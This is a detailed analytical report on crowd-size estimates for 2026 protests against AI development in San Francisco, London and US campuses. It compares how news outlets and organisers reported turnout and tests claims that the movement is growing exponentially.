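One news report put the crowd at around 400, but the origin of that number is unclear. Neither Hunter nor Sloan used it, and there is no prominent organiser's figure it could have come from. It is compatible with Hunter's "hundreds", as any number from 200 to 900 would be, but harder to reconcile with Sloan's "low hundreds", which most people would take to mean 100 to 300. Both could still describe the same march if 400 was an estimate of everyone who took part and Sloan was judging the crowd around him. Without knowing who produced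 the 400 or what they counted, it is safer to rely on the two eyewitnesses, whose accounts suggest a crowd of perhaps 200 to 300.

In one photo caption, Hunter describes "dozens of protesters" in front of OpenAI's office, referring only to the people visible in the photograph. Someone could easily have mistaken this for a crowd estimate and reported a much smaller march than the one in the headline.

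Stop the AI Race wanted its July march to be larger than the one in March. The group promised "We're going bigger this time!" on its event page and said that the route might depend on turnout (Stop The AI Race, 2026). The July march probably was larger, since nobody with direct knowledge had claimed more than "nearly 200" for March and both eyewitnesses in July wrote of hundreds. But if Trazzi's March figure was accurate and "low hundreds" meant 200, attendance had hardly grown.

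### How the demands changed

The demand for a conditional pause was almost the same in July as in March. Sloan's version adds that the other labs must pause "credibly", which is consistent with the group's earlier request for independent auditors.

The organisers changed the list of people they addressed between March and July. In March they wanted commitments from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. They left out Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind because he had said at Davos in January that he would be open to a conditional pause. For July they dropped Musk and added Hassabis. The event page gave no reason for the change. It still mentioned Hassabis's remark at Davos, so the organisers may have decided that they also wanted a promise from him.

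By then, one company had also moved closer to the marchers' demand. Sloan quoted a recent post from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which said of a verified global slowdown that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". The post states only an expectation, and it depends on someone first building a system to check that other developers had really stopped. Still, it is close enough to what the marchers wanted that Sloan saw their demand reflected in it.

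In September, the marchers went on to City Hall and also called on local officials to declare an emergency over AI.

### 17 September: one march or two?

Dreamforce is the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. About two dozen protesters gathered outside on its last day, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, Torrez's (2026) report for the television station KTVU. In the first version, published just after six in the morning, Torrez wrote only that protesters were gathering. The number appeared in an update that afternoon, so it wasn't a forecast copied from the organisers' announcement. Someone at the station probably counted the crowd or estimated it by eye, which would give similar figures for a group this small.

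Four days later, the conservative site Legal Insurrection published *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), which described "a small but vocal contingent" outside OpenAI and Anthropic "on Friday". This appears to have been a second protest, because KTVU's rally was on a Thursday and Eastman did not place the marchers at Dreamforce.

The march reported for Friday was almost certainly the one held on Thursday. Welborn (2026) republished the start of Eastman's article on HotAir, another conservative site, including a passage that Eastman had quoted from the New York Post. The Post reported that a few dozen people had marched on Thursday from OpenAI to Anthropic, which it described as adjacent to Dreamforce, and then to City Hall. A rally outside Dreamforce and a march past Anthropic could therefore be the same event. Eastman's complaint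 about custom T-shirts also links to the Post's story about the Thursday march. "Friday" was most likely a mistake, and there is no sign of another march on that Friday.

KTVU's "about two dozen" is slightly lower than the Post's "a few dozen", which suggests at least 36. Some may have joined after KTVU's crew made its estimate, or the Post may have used the phrase loosely. The crowd was probably between 20 and 50 people.

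| March | Source | Wording | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Trazzi | "Nearly 200" | Organiser's figure, close to the 189 sign-ups |
| 21 March | exchange4media | "Nearly 200" | Same as the organiser's figure, with his post embedded |
| 21 March | Dada | "Nearly 200" | No source given |
| 21 March | Campbell | "Dozens" | Eyewitness estimate, first stop only |
| 21 March | Mudgal | "Hundreds" | Summary of an article with "dozens" |
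| 11 July | Hunter | "Hundreds" | Eyewitness estimate |
| 11 July | Sloan | "Low hundreds" | Eyewitness estimate by a marcher |
| 11 July | A news report | Around 400 | Unknown |
| 17 September | Torrez | "About two dozen" | Counted or judged by eye |
| 17 September | New York Post | "A few dozen" | No method given |
| 17 September | Eastman | "Small but vocal contingent" | Apparently based on the Post |

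### How the wording changes the impression

Suppose exactly 190 people took part in the March protest. "Nearly 200" and "dozens" would both be accurate, although few readers would picture a crowd that size when they read "dozens". "Hundreds" would be slightly wrong, because it implies at least 200, but many editors would let it through. Depending on which term an article used, a reader might imagine 40 people in front of an office or 500 filling a street.

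Writers also choose what to compare a crowd with. Trazzi compared his with earlier American protests about AI safety, by which standard fewer than 200 people was a national record. The Post compared a few dozen marchers with the more than 40,000 people who attended Dreamforce that week, and wrote that the protest had drawn "only a small crowd". Both comparisons use true figures, but the second is weak evidence of the level of public concern, because people attend Dreamforce for work and their firms generally pay.

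The writers' political sympathies show more in their adjectives than in their numbers. Sloan, who supported the marchers, wrote "a big crowd" but in the same sentence gave an estimate that many people would consider small. Eastman, who opposed them, wrote "small" and repeated the Post's figure of "a few dozen", which is if anything higher than KTVU's. The crowd was small enough that a hostile writer had no need to understate its size. Eastman instead attacked the marchers' motives, comparing their warnings to earlier episodes of "mass hysteria" and arguing that matching T-shirts and a carefully prepared message did not look like the work of a grassroots movement.

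Sloan had asked a similar question in July, though more cheerfully, about who had paid for the marching band. Both questions are fair, but T-shirts for a few dozen people cost little and are weak evidence that anyone manufactured the marchers' concern.

Publishing a number partly guards against this, because readers who see "about two dozen" can decide for themselves whether that is small. A reporter who writes "small but vocal" has already made that judgment for them, and the phrase could describe 15 people or 150.

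### Why did so few people come in September?

The September march was probably less than a quarter the size of July's, though it should have been the largest of the three if headlines alone determined turnout. AI risk was prominent in the news that week. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, announced the march two days beforehand and noted that Amodei had just endorsed slowing down the AI race and that OpenAI had postponed its IPO.

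The day of the week is the best-supported explanation for the small turnout. The March and July marches were on Saturdays, while this one began on a Thursday morning, when most people are at work or in class. Other weekday protests outside OpenAI were also small. KQED reported about a dozen people on a Monday morning in May 2024, and Platformer reported about three dozen on a Tuesday in early March 2026. The 2026 protest is the more useful comparison because less than three weeks later, on a Saturday, Stop the AI Race drew between 100 and 200 people in the same city.

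The pattern is less clear in London. PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind on a Monday in June 2025 was much bigger than the one in Parliament Square on a Sunday that February, which the organisers had neglected. Holding a protest on a weekday probably reduces turnout, but enough organising can make up for it.

The organisers clearly gave people enough warning of the July march. They first announced it for 27 June, weeks in advance and before the route was decided, and a later listing by Stop The AI Race (2026) gave the new date of 11 July. The September march certainly had an event page and local press coverage by the Tuesday of that week, but the group may have announced it long before.

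Short notice would not explain the turnout well. Platformer called the Tuesday protest in March "spur-of-the-moment", but it drew about three dozen people, at least as many as KTVU saw in September. That crowd was reacting to OpenAI's deal with the military, and a specific event like that may bring people out more quickly than a general worry does.

The effect of organising work is harder to judge, because Stop the AI Race has not said how many hours it put into each march. It prepared custom T-shirts and marching robots for September, but these don't show how many people the organisers called or which other groups they invited. Joseph Miller credited that kind of work for the turnout in London. His explanation could be right for San Francisco too, but it can't be tested with what has been published about these marches.

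The new demand could also have discouraged some people from marching. Sloan said he had joined in July because the request was simple and the companies could conceivably grant it. Asking a city to declare an emergency is less simple, and the effect of a declaration is less obvious. But Sloan is one marcher, and he didn't say whether he stayed away in September.

The organisers may also have cared less about turnout this time. People who have to be at work can't join a march on the last day of Dreamforce, but thousands of people from the technology industry are there to see it. Two dozen people with robots may be enough to get that audience's attention, and they did get the New York Post to cover the march.

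The low turnout is weak evidence against the simplest version of Miller's argument that progress in AI will itself drive the movement's growth. The crowd shrank while public alarm was rising, but the march also differed from the earlier ones in its day, demand and setting. A Saturday march in the same week, with the demand made in July, would have been a fairer test. The next San Francisco rallies, on Tuesday 20 October and Saturday 14 November, can't settle the question either, because they had other organisers.

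## The London marches of late 2026 and the claim that turnout doubles

Two London marches in late 2026 were a fairer test of the movement's growth than San Francisco's Thursday protest. PauseAI UK held the first on Saturday 21 November, and Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion held the second on Saturday 5 December. Both went from the BBC's headquarters in Portland Place to Downing Street. Nobody seems to have published a methodical count of either.

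### 21 November: "hundreds" or about 1,000

*Joseph Miller's quick takes* announced the November protest as the "March Against AI Extinction". Some reports afterwards put the crowd at about 1,000 and others at "hundreds".

The first reported size of the crowd was "hundreds", in Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026), which went online at 9.15 p.m. London time on the day of the march. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* uses the same word. Anadolu is Turkey's state news agency, and its report has a London dateline and several photographs. Haberler, a Turkish news site, was probably republishing the agency's story, since the wording is very similar. If so, the two reports are a single eyewitness estimate, by an outlet with no obvious stake in the size of the crowd.

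The earliest known use of the higher figure is in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, which the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS published on 22 November. It gives the turnout as "cerca de mil personas" (close to a thousand people) without citing a source. The article quotes a marcher as having spoken to "international media", so the writer was presumably working from other coverage and may have found the number there. Two weeks later, Mills wrote that the march had drawn around 1,000 people and, in the same sentence, reported that PauseAI described it as its largest rally to date.

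It would explain this if both writers got the figure indirectly from an organiser, but PauseAI does not seem to have published a statement after the march, although it issued a press release with a crowd figure on the day of the February march. No prominent British report gives a number for November either, so it isn't known who first estimated 1,000 or how.

A crowd of 950 would fit both descriptions. But a reporter who thought nearly a thousand people were there would probably have written that, because it makes a better story than "hundreds". Anadolu Ajansı also used "hundreds" for the February march, when the crowd probably peaked at 200 to 300. Under the Crowd Counting Consortium's rules, which don't apply in Britain, the November march would get a low figure of 200, a high figure of 1,000 and an average of 600, and the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate. In a column six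 metres wide, at one person per square metre, 1,000 people would stretch for about 170 metres and 400 people for about 70, so one photograph from an upstairs window could have settled the question.

The marchers' demands are clearer than they were in February because one group called the march. According to CiudadCCS, PauseAI UK demanded an international treaty to halt the training of the most advanced models. One marcher wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence and compared it to the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Anadolu Ajansı reported only that speakers asked the government for stricter regulation. It also translated the group's name as "Stop AI", the name of a different group with a different demand.

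### 5 December: "hundreds" again

Murden (2026) reported the December march in the newspaper Socialist Worker that evening, under the headline *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*. Mills also wrote "hundreds", and neither explained the estimate. Socialist Worker supported the march, so it had no reason to understate the turnout.

Pull The Plug had billed the event as "a major national demonstration" and let supporters book buses to it, but it does not seem to have published a turnout figure. The Metropolitan Police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon, according to Mills, but they do not seem to have given a crowd size either.

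The only exact number from either march is 35, the size of a group that came by coach from north Devon. A coach party is easy to count. The group opposes plans for a data centre and a battery storage site near Great Torrington. It would have made up about one in six marchers if the crowd was 200, or one in 26 if it was 900.

Murden also described a speaker who opposed a data centre in Brick Lane, east London, largely because of the local housing crisis, and a student worried about graduating into widespread unemployment. Pull The Plug's sign-up form let people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. The organisers could use these choices to say roughly which causes had brought people to register, but they don't appear to have done so.

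Pull the Plug claimed that 500 people took part over the whole day in February. The "hundreds" reported in December could be more or fewer than that, so the reports do not show whether its marches are growing.

Adding the November and December crowds together could also count some people twice. Many people had come to the February march for both PauseAI and Pull the Plug, and some of them may have walked the same route in both November and December. If 1,000 people marched in November and 500 in December, between 1,000 and 1,500 different people took part.

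### What a seven-month doubling predicts

In June 2026 Joseph Miller claimed that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had doubled roughly every seven months since the chapter began. If that continued, turnout after t months would be

N(t) = N_0 × 2^(t/T)

where N_0 is the turnout at the start and T is the doubling time. The November march came 8.7 months after the February one. Starting from 300 people, a seven-month doubling time predicts 300 × 2^(8.7/7), or about 710.

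That falls between the two descriptions of the November crowd, but the prediction depends on which February figure goes into the formula. The result is about 360 if the starting figure is 150, PauseAI's probable share of the crowd, and about 1,190 if it is Pull the Plug's 500. Almost any number reported in November would have matched the claim for one of these starting points.

The formula can also be turned round to find the doubling time that two turnouts imply:

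T = t / log₂(N/N_0)

| February | November | What the comparison assumes | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1,000 | Only PauseAI's half of the February crowd counts | 3.2 months |
| 200 | 1,000 | Reporters' "couple of hundred" was right | 3.8 months |
| 300 | 1,000 | PauseAI's February figure was right | 5 months |
| 500 | 1,000 | Pull the Plug's whole-day figure was right | 8.7 months |
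| 300 | 600 | The November crowd was midway between 200 and 1,000 | 8.7 months |
| 300 | 500 | "Hundreds" meant 500 | 12 months |
| 300 | 300 | "Hundreds" meant 300 | No growth |

The 500 in February was cumulative attendance, so it should be compared with a cumulative figure for November, but nobody has said whether the 1,000 was cumulative. The 150 is the right starting point for tracking how many people will march for a pause. It gives the fastest growth in the table, but it comes from splitting a larger total, and both the total and the split are uncertain.

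### Why a few rough points cannot fix a growth rate

A longer series should help, since an error in one crowd figure matters less when there are several others. Steady exponential growth looks straight when the logarithm of each turnout is plotted against its date, so the usual method is to fit a straight line to that plot and calculate the doubling time from its slope.

PauseAI UK's turnouts from November 2023 to February 2026 were probably about 40, 40, 20, 75 and 300. A line fitted to those five points on a logarithmic scale gives a doubling time of 11 months. Replacing the 300 with 150 makes it 16 months. Adding the May 2023 protest, which had two people outside Google DeepMind, brings it down to a little over six months, close to Miller's figure. That protest has a large effect on the estimate because the step from 2 to 40 is bigger on a logarithmic scale than the step from 40 to 300.

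The statistical uncertainty is just as wide. Even if all five counts are treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the five-point fit runs from turnout doubling in under four months to turnout shrinking. Including November 2026 shortens the estimated doubling time from 11 months to 7.5 if 1,000 people came, or to 9 if 500 did. Seven months is a reasonable guess, as are five and twelve.

More data of the same kind wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because the data points measure different things. The February march had two main organisers, and about half the marchers came with Pull the Plug. Joining with a group of equal size doubles the crowd once, but it isn't evidence of how turnout will change over the next seven months. PauseAI's own march in November may or may not have drawn people who came with Pull the Plug in February.

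According to Miller, turnout also depends on how much work the organisers put in. The comparison between February and November leaves out PauseAI UK's protest at Downing Street on a Tuesday in September, which has no prominent count. If 100 people came to that protest, turnout fell by two-thirds from February and then rose again in November.

In September, Miller told Foot that the group had grown along "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI", but that everything had suddenly changed in the previous week. Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic with his warning about extinction, and AI agents that hacked companies were in the news. If Miller was right, the November crowd was partly the result of a sudden jump in concern and should not be treated as the next point on the old curve. Turnout at two marches nine months apart is not enough to tell whether support grew steadily or stayed flat and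 then jumped.

Event registrations avoid some of these difficulties, and Miller pointed out that PauseAI's registrations showed a similar trend. They rose from 128 for the DeepMind protest in June 2025 to 227 for the February march, which implies a doubling time of about 10 months. But the Westminster protest in November 2024 had only 10, so registrations had doubled about every two months between then and the DeepMind protest. On this measure growth was slowing, although someone else had hosted the Westminster protest.

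### Would turnout grow exponentially in theory?

Miller also gave a reason to expect exponential growth. In his view, the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve. As AI improves, more people see enough evidence to worry, so he argues that exponential progress in AI should bring similar growth in the number of worried people.

If the evidence builds up steadily, the bell curve implies that the convinced group takes longer and longer to double. Suppose the evidence at first convinces only people whose thresholds are at least four standard deviations below the average, about 3 in every 100,000. When it reaches three standard deviations below, the group is 43 times as large. The next equal step multiplies it by 17, and the one after that by 7. To keep the doubling time constant, the evidence would have to build up faster and faster, at just the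 right pace. Miller expects AI progress to accelerate, so that could happen, but nothing in the model ensures that pace.

Miller acknowledged that concern also has to turn into attendance. In June he said PauseAI UK had perhaps 100 volunteers who would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. If 1,000 people marched in November, most must have come from outside that group.

### The objection and Miller's reply

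A commenter on Miller's fundraising review objected that the last figure on its attendance chart included Pull the Plug's supporters, while the earlier figures did not. Without those supporters, the growth did not look clearly exponential. The commenter's own figures for the early protests are probably too low, but the point about Pull the Plug is right regardless.

Miller replied that he had not meant anyone to take seven months seriously as a specific number, and that the chart was there to show that the protests were growing and that the growth was getting faster. This is a much more modest claim. The growth itself is well supported, since the chapter went from two people to at least a couple of hundred in under three years, but whether it was getting faster depends heavily on the uncertain February figure.

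The reply is candid, but the review's argument relied partly on the original number. Miller described two routes to success there. In one, protests double in size every seven months until an AI catastrophe alarms the public, after which PauseAI UK brings a million people to Westminster. The commenter calculated that doubling alone would produce a march of about 10,000 by February 2029, so the catastrophe would have to multiply the crowd by 100. Without a catastrophe, a march of 300 that doubled every seven months would not reach a million until the end of 2032.

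Miller set a more useful target in the same review. He wanted to hold a protest within about six months that was at least twice as large as the February march, which means at least 600 people if the February figure of 300 was right. A single count would be enough to check this, without fitting a curve. The November march met the target if 1,000 people came, but the reported turnout of "hundreds" is too vague to show whether it did.

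### The "largest ever" claims

Organisers and supporters have claimed at least nine times that an AI protest was, or would be, the largest of some kind. Five of those claims are about the London march of February 2026. They sound alike, but some refer to broader categories than others. Protests about AI safety are mainly about losing control of advanced systems. Protests about the risks of AI might also cover surveillance or lost jobs, and protests about AI of any kind include those against data centres. A march can therefore be the largest in a narrow category but much smaller than the largest in a broader one.

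| Date of claim | Who made it | Largest what? | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | PauseAI's organisers, the day before | AI safety protest, across seven places | Probably, though there is no known total |
| June 2025 | PauseAI | PauseAI protest | Probably in one place, if about 75 came |
| Before 28 February 2026 | PauseAI, event page | Protest "focused exclusively on the risks of AI" | Probably, on a broad reading of "risks" |
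| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI, press release headline | AI safety protest | Probably, even counting only PauseAI's half |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI, press release text | Protest "focused specifically on AI" | Plausible, if strikes don't count |
| March 2026 | Extinction Rebellion UK | Protest "about the use of AI" | Plausible, but not with "thousands" |
| March 2026 | Trazzi | AI safety protest in the US | Probably |
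| June 2026 | Miller | AI protest in the world | Unclear |
| November 2026 | PauseAI, via Mills | PauseAI rally | Yes, if clearly more than 300 came |

The claims to be the largest AI safety protest are the most likely to be true, because earlier protests were so small. Before October 2023, the largest in any one city had probably drawn no more than a few dozen people. Before February 2026, the largest was probably the June 2025 protest outside Google DeepMind, which drew about 75. If half of the February marchers came with PauseAI, they would have exceeded that number even without counting those who came with Pull the Plug.

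That record may not have lasted long. Three weeks later, Trazzi claimed nearly 200 marchers in San Francisco, fewer than 300 but more than the 150 who probably marched with PauseAI in London. Trazzi avoided the comparison by claiming only an American record. The San Francisco march of July 2026 was larger than London's 300 if the unexplained report of 400 was right, but probably not if the two eyewitnesses were right.

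In the headline of its press release, PauseAI called the march the largest AI safety protest, and a few lines later it called it the largest protest focused specifically on AI. The second claim is much harder to defend, because it requires the march to be larger than every local protest against a data centre as well. The march on Virginia's state capital that winter drew 200 people, fewer than PauseAI's figure of 300 for London but as many as reporters saw there. The Hollywood strikes of 2023 were much larger than any of these marches, but AI was only one of the strikers' grievances, so "focused specifically" reasonably excludes them.

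In June, Miller called the February march the largest AI protest in the world. By then, ACLED had counted dozens more American demonstrations against data centres, any of which could have drawn more than 300 people.

The November march was probably PauseAI's largest up to then, since it would fall short of the record only if "hundreds" meant 300 or fewer. The case for calling it the largest AI protest of any kind is weaker, because the Dublin march against data centres that month was twice as large as the highest estimate for London, going by the higher of Dublin's two reported figures.

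## Counts of cities instead of people: international protest days and the October 2026 walkout

Groups whose supporters live in many cities often hold small protests on the same day instead of gathering in one place, as the London marches did. They tend to publish the number of places rather than the number of people. For the National Walkout to Freeze AI on 20 October 2026, the best-known figure was 50 US cities and college campuses. Local reporters gave crowd sizes for at least three of these places, with about two dozen people at one and "dozens" at each of the other two.

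### Why organisers count places

Organisers know how many places will hold protests before anyone turns up, because local hosts have told them about their events. Counting people would require someone at every site and someone else to collect the results. The number of places also makes the protests sound bigger, since "protests in 50 cities" sounds like a national movement even if each one drew only twenty people and would look weak on its own.

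Irreplaceable, which called the October walkout, wants a federal law, and protesting in many places may also help it get one. Each member of Congress answers to the voters of one state or district, so 20 people in Leesburg, Georgia, may help the campaign more than another 20 in San Francisco.

But a count of places, like a count of demonstrations, leaves out how many people came to each one. It may include places where the protest never happened. It may also count one crowd several times, if people from several places on the list went to the same rally. A group can also raise its next count by splitting one rally of 40 people into four rallies of ten in different places.

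### PauseAI's and Stop AI's protest days

On 20 October 2023, less than two weeks before the first AI Safety Summit, PauseAI's organisers announced protests for the next day in seven cities in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. They wanted governments to forbid companies from building superintelligence, and companies to say publicly that they supported a pause in principle. Another group, Align the World, organised the Ottawa protest.

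The organisers claimed a record in advance, based on the number of places and perhaps on sign-ups. None of the seven protests has a prominent head count. If each had drawn 40 people, as the Bletchley Park protest probably did eleven days later, the total would have been 280. The actual total was probably lower, because Bletchley Park had a summit to attract people and most of these cities had nothing similar.

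PauseAI's next big international protest day was 13 May 2024, before the Seoul summit, with protests in countries including the United States, Britain, Germany and Brazil. Counts are known for two of the protests. About 40 people came to the one in London, although a less likely reading of PauseAI UK's chart gives 20. KQED reported about a dozen outside OpenAI in San Francisco, almost certainly on the same day. London and San Francisco, two of the cities where the movement was best organised, together drew about 50 people.

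For the February 2025 protests around the Paris summit, the only prominent count is of the 20 or so people in London.

Stop AI's march of 14 November 2026 took place in six cities, San Francisco, Washington, New York, Toronto, Montreal and Paris. The French group Pause IA had called its own march in Paris for the same date. If Stop AI counted that march as one of its six, the Paris crowd came mainly to demand an international treaty rather than the permanent ban Stop AI wants. There is no prominent head count for any of the six cities, so it is unclear whether Wynd Kaufmyn's jailing in August brought Stop AI more marchers.

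### What the walkout demanded

Irreplaceable told supporters that the people, rather than the chief executives of big technology companies, should decide the future of AI. *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy*, a 2026 notice for a workshop at MIT, described the walkout's demand more specifically as a pause in AI development until there was a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits.

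A plan is a much easier condition to meet than the guarantee of safety that PauseAI wants. Congress could agree on a plan much sooner, so a freeze on these terms might be short.

Students often gave different reasons for joining from those on the organisers' page. There, Irreplaceable quoted an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. But students at SUNY Purchase, a state university campus north of New York City, talked mainly about work and learning, according to News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). One worried that AI would replace entry-level jobs such as coding. Another complained that people now needed AI to write basic essays. A freeze on frontier models might help with the first problem but not the second.

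### What the 50 places were

The figure of 50 comes from KQED, which gave no source for it. Its article came out on the day of the walkout, when no reporter could have checked 50 sites across the country. The number almost certainly came from the organisers, and it probably counted places where someone had planned a walkout, whether or not one took place.

It may have been easy to get a place onto the list, because Irreplaceable's website invited anyone to host a new walkout by filling in a form. A few days before the event, the site listed 22 places, in 12 states and Washington DC, with the words "Details coming soon" and the same sign-up link. San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York were not among them, so this wasn't the full list. If the 50 places included all 22, nearly half still had no published time or venue.

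Some of the preparation was late. The MIT workshop, where participants could offer to help organise the walkout, took place only seven days before it.

Students from several of the places on the list probably formed a single crowd in Boston. Five of the 22 were colleges in or near the city: Boston University, Northeastern, MIT, Wellesley and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported two days before the walkout that organisers expected students from all five, along with others from Harvard and Tufts, to gather outside the State House from 1 p.m. to 3 p.m. If the 50 counted all seven institutions separately, there were at most 44 separate crowds. Students may also have walked out on their own campuses first, but adding those walkouts to the State House rally would count the same people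 twice.

The organisers told Boston 25 News that the Boston event was one of "several" planned in major cities. "Several" is fewer than 50, which suggests that most of the 50 places were campuses and smaller towns.

### The local head counts

KQED reported about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. The article gave this figure within a few lines of the count of 50 places, so readers could at least see how small one of the rallies was.

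In Boston, a State House News Service reporter saw "dozens of people" on the State House steps, according to *Ralliers demand frontier AI freeze at Beacon Hill rally* (Daily Hampshire Gazette, 2026). Even if that meant 60 people, it would be an average of fewer than nine from each of the seven institutions, and fewer still if the crowd included the professors and other workers the organisers had also expected.

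The third figure comes from News 12 Westchester, which said in the introduction to its report that "dozens" of students walked out at SUNY Purchase. The main text gives the figure without naming the college, just after mentioning that students at Fordham University had also walked out, so a reader who skipped the introduction could take "dozens" as the total for both. There is no separate figure for Fordham.

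A possible fifth event took place in San Diego. Hyson (2026), in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*, reported on the same day that students at San Diego State were protesting the California State University system's three-year, $39 million contract with the company. The date suggests a connection with the walkout, but the students' demand was different, since cancelling the contract would not stop OpenAI from training new models.

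KQED also mentioned rallies in Los Angeles, New York and Florida but gave no numbers for them. Irreplaceable does not seem to have published a national total.

| Date | Organiser | Places announced | Events with some record | Known head counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2023 | PauseAI | 7, in 6 countries | London | None |
| 13 May 2024 | PauseAI | Several countries | London, San Francisco | About 40 (or 20); about a dozen |
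| February 2025 | PauseAI | Several countries | London | Around 20 |
| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable | 50 US cities and campuses | San Francisco, Boston, SUNY Purchase, Fordham | About two dozen; "dozens"; "dozens"; none |
| 14 November 2026 | Stop AI | 6 cities, in 3 countries | Unclear | None |

### From 50 places to a number of people

A rough estimate is that 1,200 people took part, if all 50 places drew two dozen people, as San Francisco did. The other two counts, reported as "dozens", seem consistent with this because the Crowd Counting Consortium would enter them as 24, but 24 is a minimum. The three counts also come from places that reporters happened to visit, not from a random sample of the 50.

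Reporters are more likely to visit an AI company's headquarters or a state capitol than a campus in Edmond, Oklahoma, and organisers probably put more work into those rallies too. The typical walkout may therefore have been smaller than the ones with counts. SUNY Purchase is some evidence against this, since it is neither a headquarters nor a capitol and still drew dozens of people. But a local station chose to cover that walkout, and walkouts that nobody joined don't get reported.

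The total could also be higher than the estimate, because New York and Los Angeles have no known counts. A single rally of 1,000 people in either city would nearly double the estimate. A crowd that size would probably have made the news, but one of 200 might not have.

| Assumption | Separate crowds | Average size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the three crowds with a reported size, at the minimum | 3 | 24 | 72 |
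| Half the places produced a crowd, mostly a small one | 25 | 10 | 250 |
| Seven Boston institutions made one crowd, and all crowds matched San Francisco's | 44 | 24 | About 1,060 |
| Every place matched San Francisco | 50 | 24 | 1,200 |
| Every place drew a large "dozens" | 50 | 60 | 3,000 |

The first row is close to a minimum. The true total was probably between 250 and 3,000, but those limits come from guesses about places where no reporter is known to have counted, which are too weak a basis for a statistical range. Much larger totals are easier to rule out. A total of 10,000 would require an average of 200 people per place, several times as many as reporters saw in San Francisco.

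If even 1,200 people took part, the walkout was larger than any of the pause marches in London or San Francisco, including the London march of November 2026 at its highest estimate. With 250 people, it was about the size of the London march in February. Whether it was one of the largest AI protests so far therefore depends almost entirely on turnout at sites with no published count.

Irreplaceable could have settled this by asking each host for a photograph taken when the crowd was biggest. Photographs from even ten randomly chosen hosts would have helped. If the crowds averaged 24 people with a standard deviation of 30, which allows for many tiny walkouts and a few large ones, a sample of ten would give a national total of about 1,200, with a standard error of about 420. That estimate would still be rough, but much better than one based on three places picked by newsrooms.

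A student walkout over a different cause shows why the number of places is a poor guide to the number of people. On 8 October 2026, students at more than 200 campuses walked out against sexual violence after an alleged gang rape at Cornell University gained national attention. Hundreds gathered at the University of California, Los Angeles, alone, according to the Daily Bruin's *Hundreds of UCLA students participate in national walkout against sexual violence* (2026). That walkout took place at about four times as many places as the one over AI, but if other campuses also drew hundreds, the difference in people was far greater. UCLA is a very large university and may have had one of the biggest crowds, so its figure can't be multiplied by 200 to estimate the total.

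The UCLA crowd also gathered on a weekday, so the Tuesday date can't fully explain the AI walkout's small crowds. A walkout has to take place on a working day, when students are already on campus and can join between classes. In Boston, though, students had to travel to the State House.

### What the partner organisations contributed

Irreplaceable listed 22 partners for the walkout, including the nurses' union, Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen, the environmental group Food & Water Watch and several youth organisations. The list could make the walkout look like the work of a very large coalition, but about two dozen people came to the San Francisco rally. At least two of them were organisers. Jeremy Ornstein of Irreplaceable led the rally, and Max Blair of Stop the AI Race spoke at it.

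Stop the AI Race had drawn about the same number to its own weekday rally outside Dreamforce a month earlier, and probably 200 to 300 people on a Saturday in July. The other 21 partners did not visibly enlarge the crowd in San Francisco, although they may have enlarged crowds elsewhere.

An organisation can become a partner by agreeing to the demand and lending its name. It may also email its members, but few are likely to act on the email. A hypothetical group with 100,000 members would supply 40 people if one in five read the message, one in 50 of those lived near a walkout and was free that afternoon, and one in ten of those went. That is an average of less than one person in each of 50 places.

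Matt Bach, president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association, the state's largest teachers' union, told the Boston rally that "our schools are not feeding troughs for AI investors", according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette. His speech showed that the union's leadership was willing to appear at a rally for a freeze, but not how many teachers agreed. Most teachers would have been at work, because the rally was on a Tuesday afternoon in term time. A headline saying that the state's largest teachers' union had joined the protest would have been fair, but the crowd numbered only in the dozens.

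## Union rolls, pickets and rallies: artists, writers and performers

The teachers' union sent its president to the Boston rally, while unions of writers, actors and animators have brought out hundreds or thousands of their own members. Some of these crowds were several times the size of most marches for a pause in AI development. But AI was often only one of their reasons for coming, and reporters tend to confuse the number of people on strike with the number who protested.

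### What creative workers object to

One complaint is that AI companies train their models on creative work without permission or payment. The authors who protested against Meta in London in 2025 objected to its use of Library Genesis, a pirate library. LoveReading's *The Society of Authors protest at Meta HQ* says that the library held over 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers, and that Meta had used it to train its Llama 3 model.

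In *Musicians Take On A.I*, Elsila (2026) explains why musicians don't think existing copyright law is enough. It would already be illegal for an AI system to reproduce a guitar riff exactly, and the copying would be easy to trace, but a model trained on a record label's entire catalogue can produce music that resembles the riff without copying it. The label may own the recordings and can sell an AI company access to all of them at once. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) is therefore trying to get consent, credit and payment written into its contract with the labels.

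The second complaint is that studios could use AI to draft scripts, draw backgrounds or voice minor characters, and hire fewer people. Paying artists for training data would not solve this, because an illustrator could receive a fee for old drawings and still lose next year's commissions.

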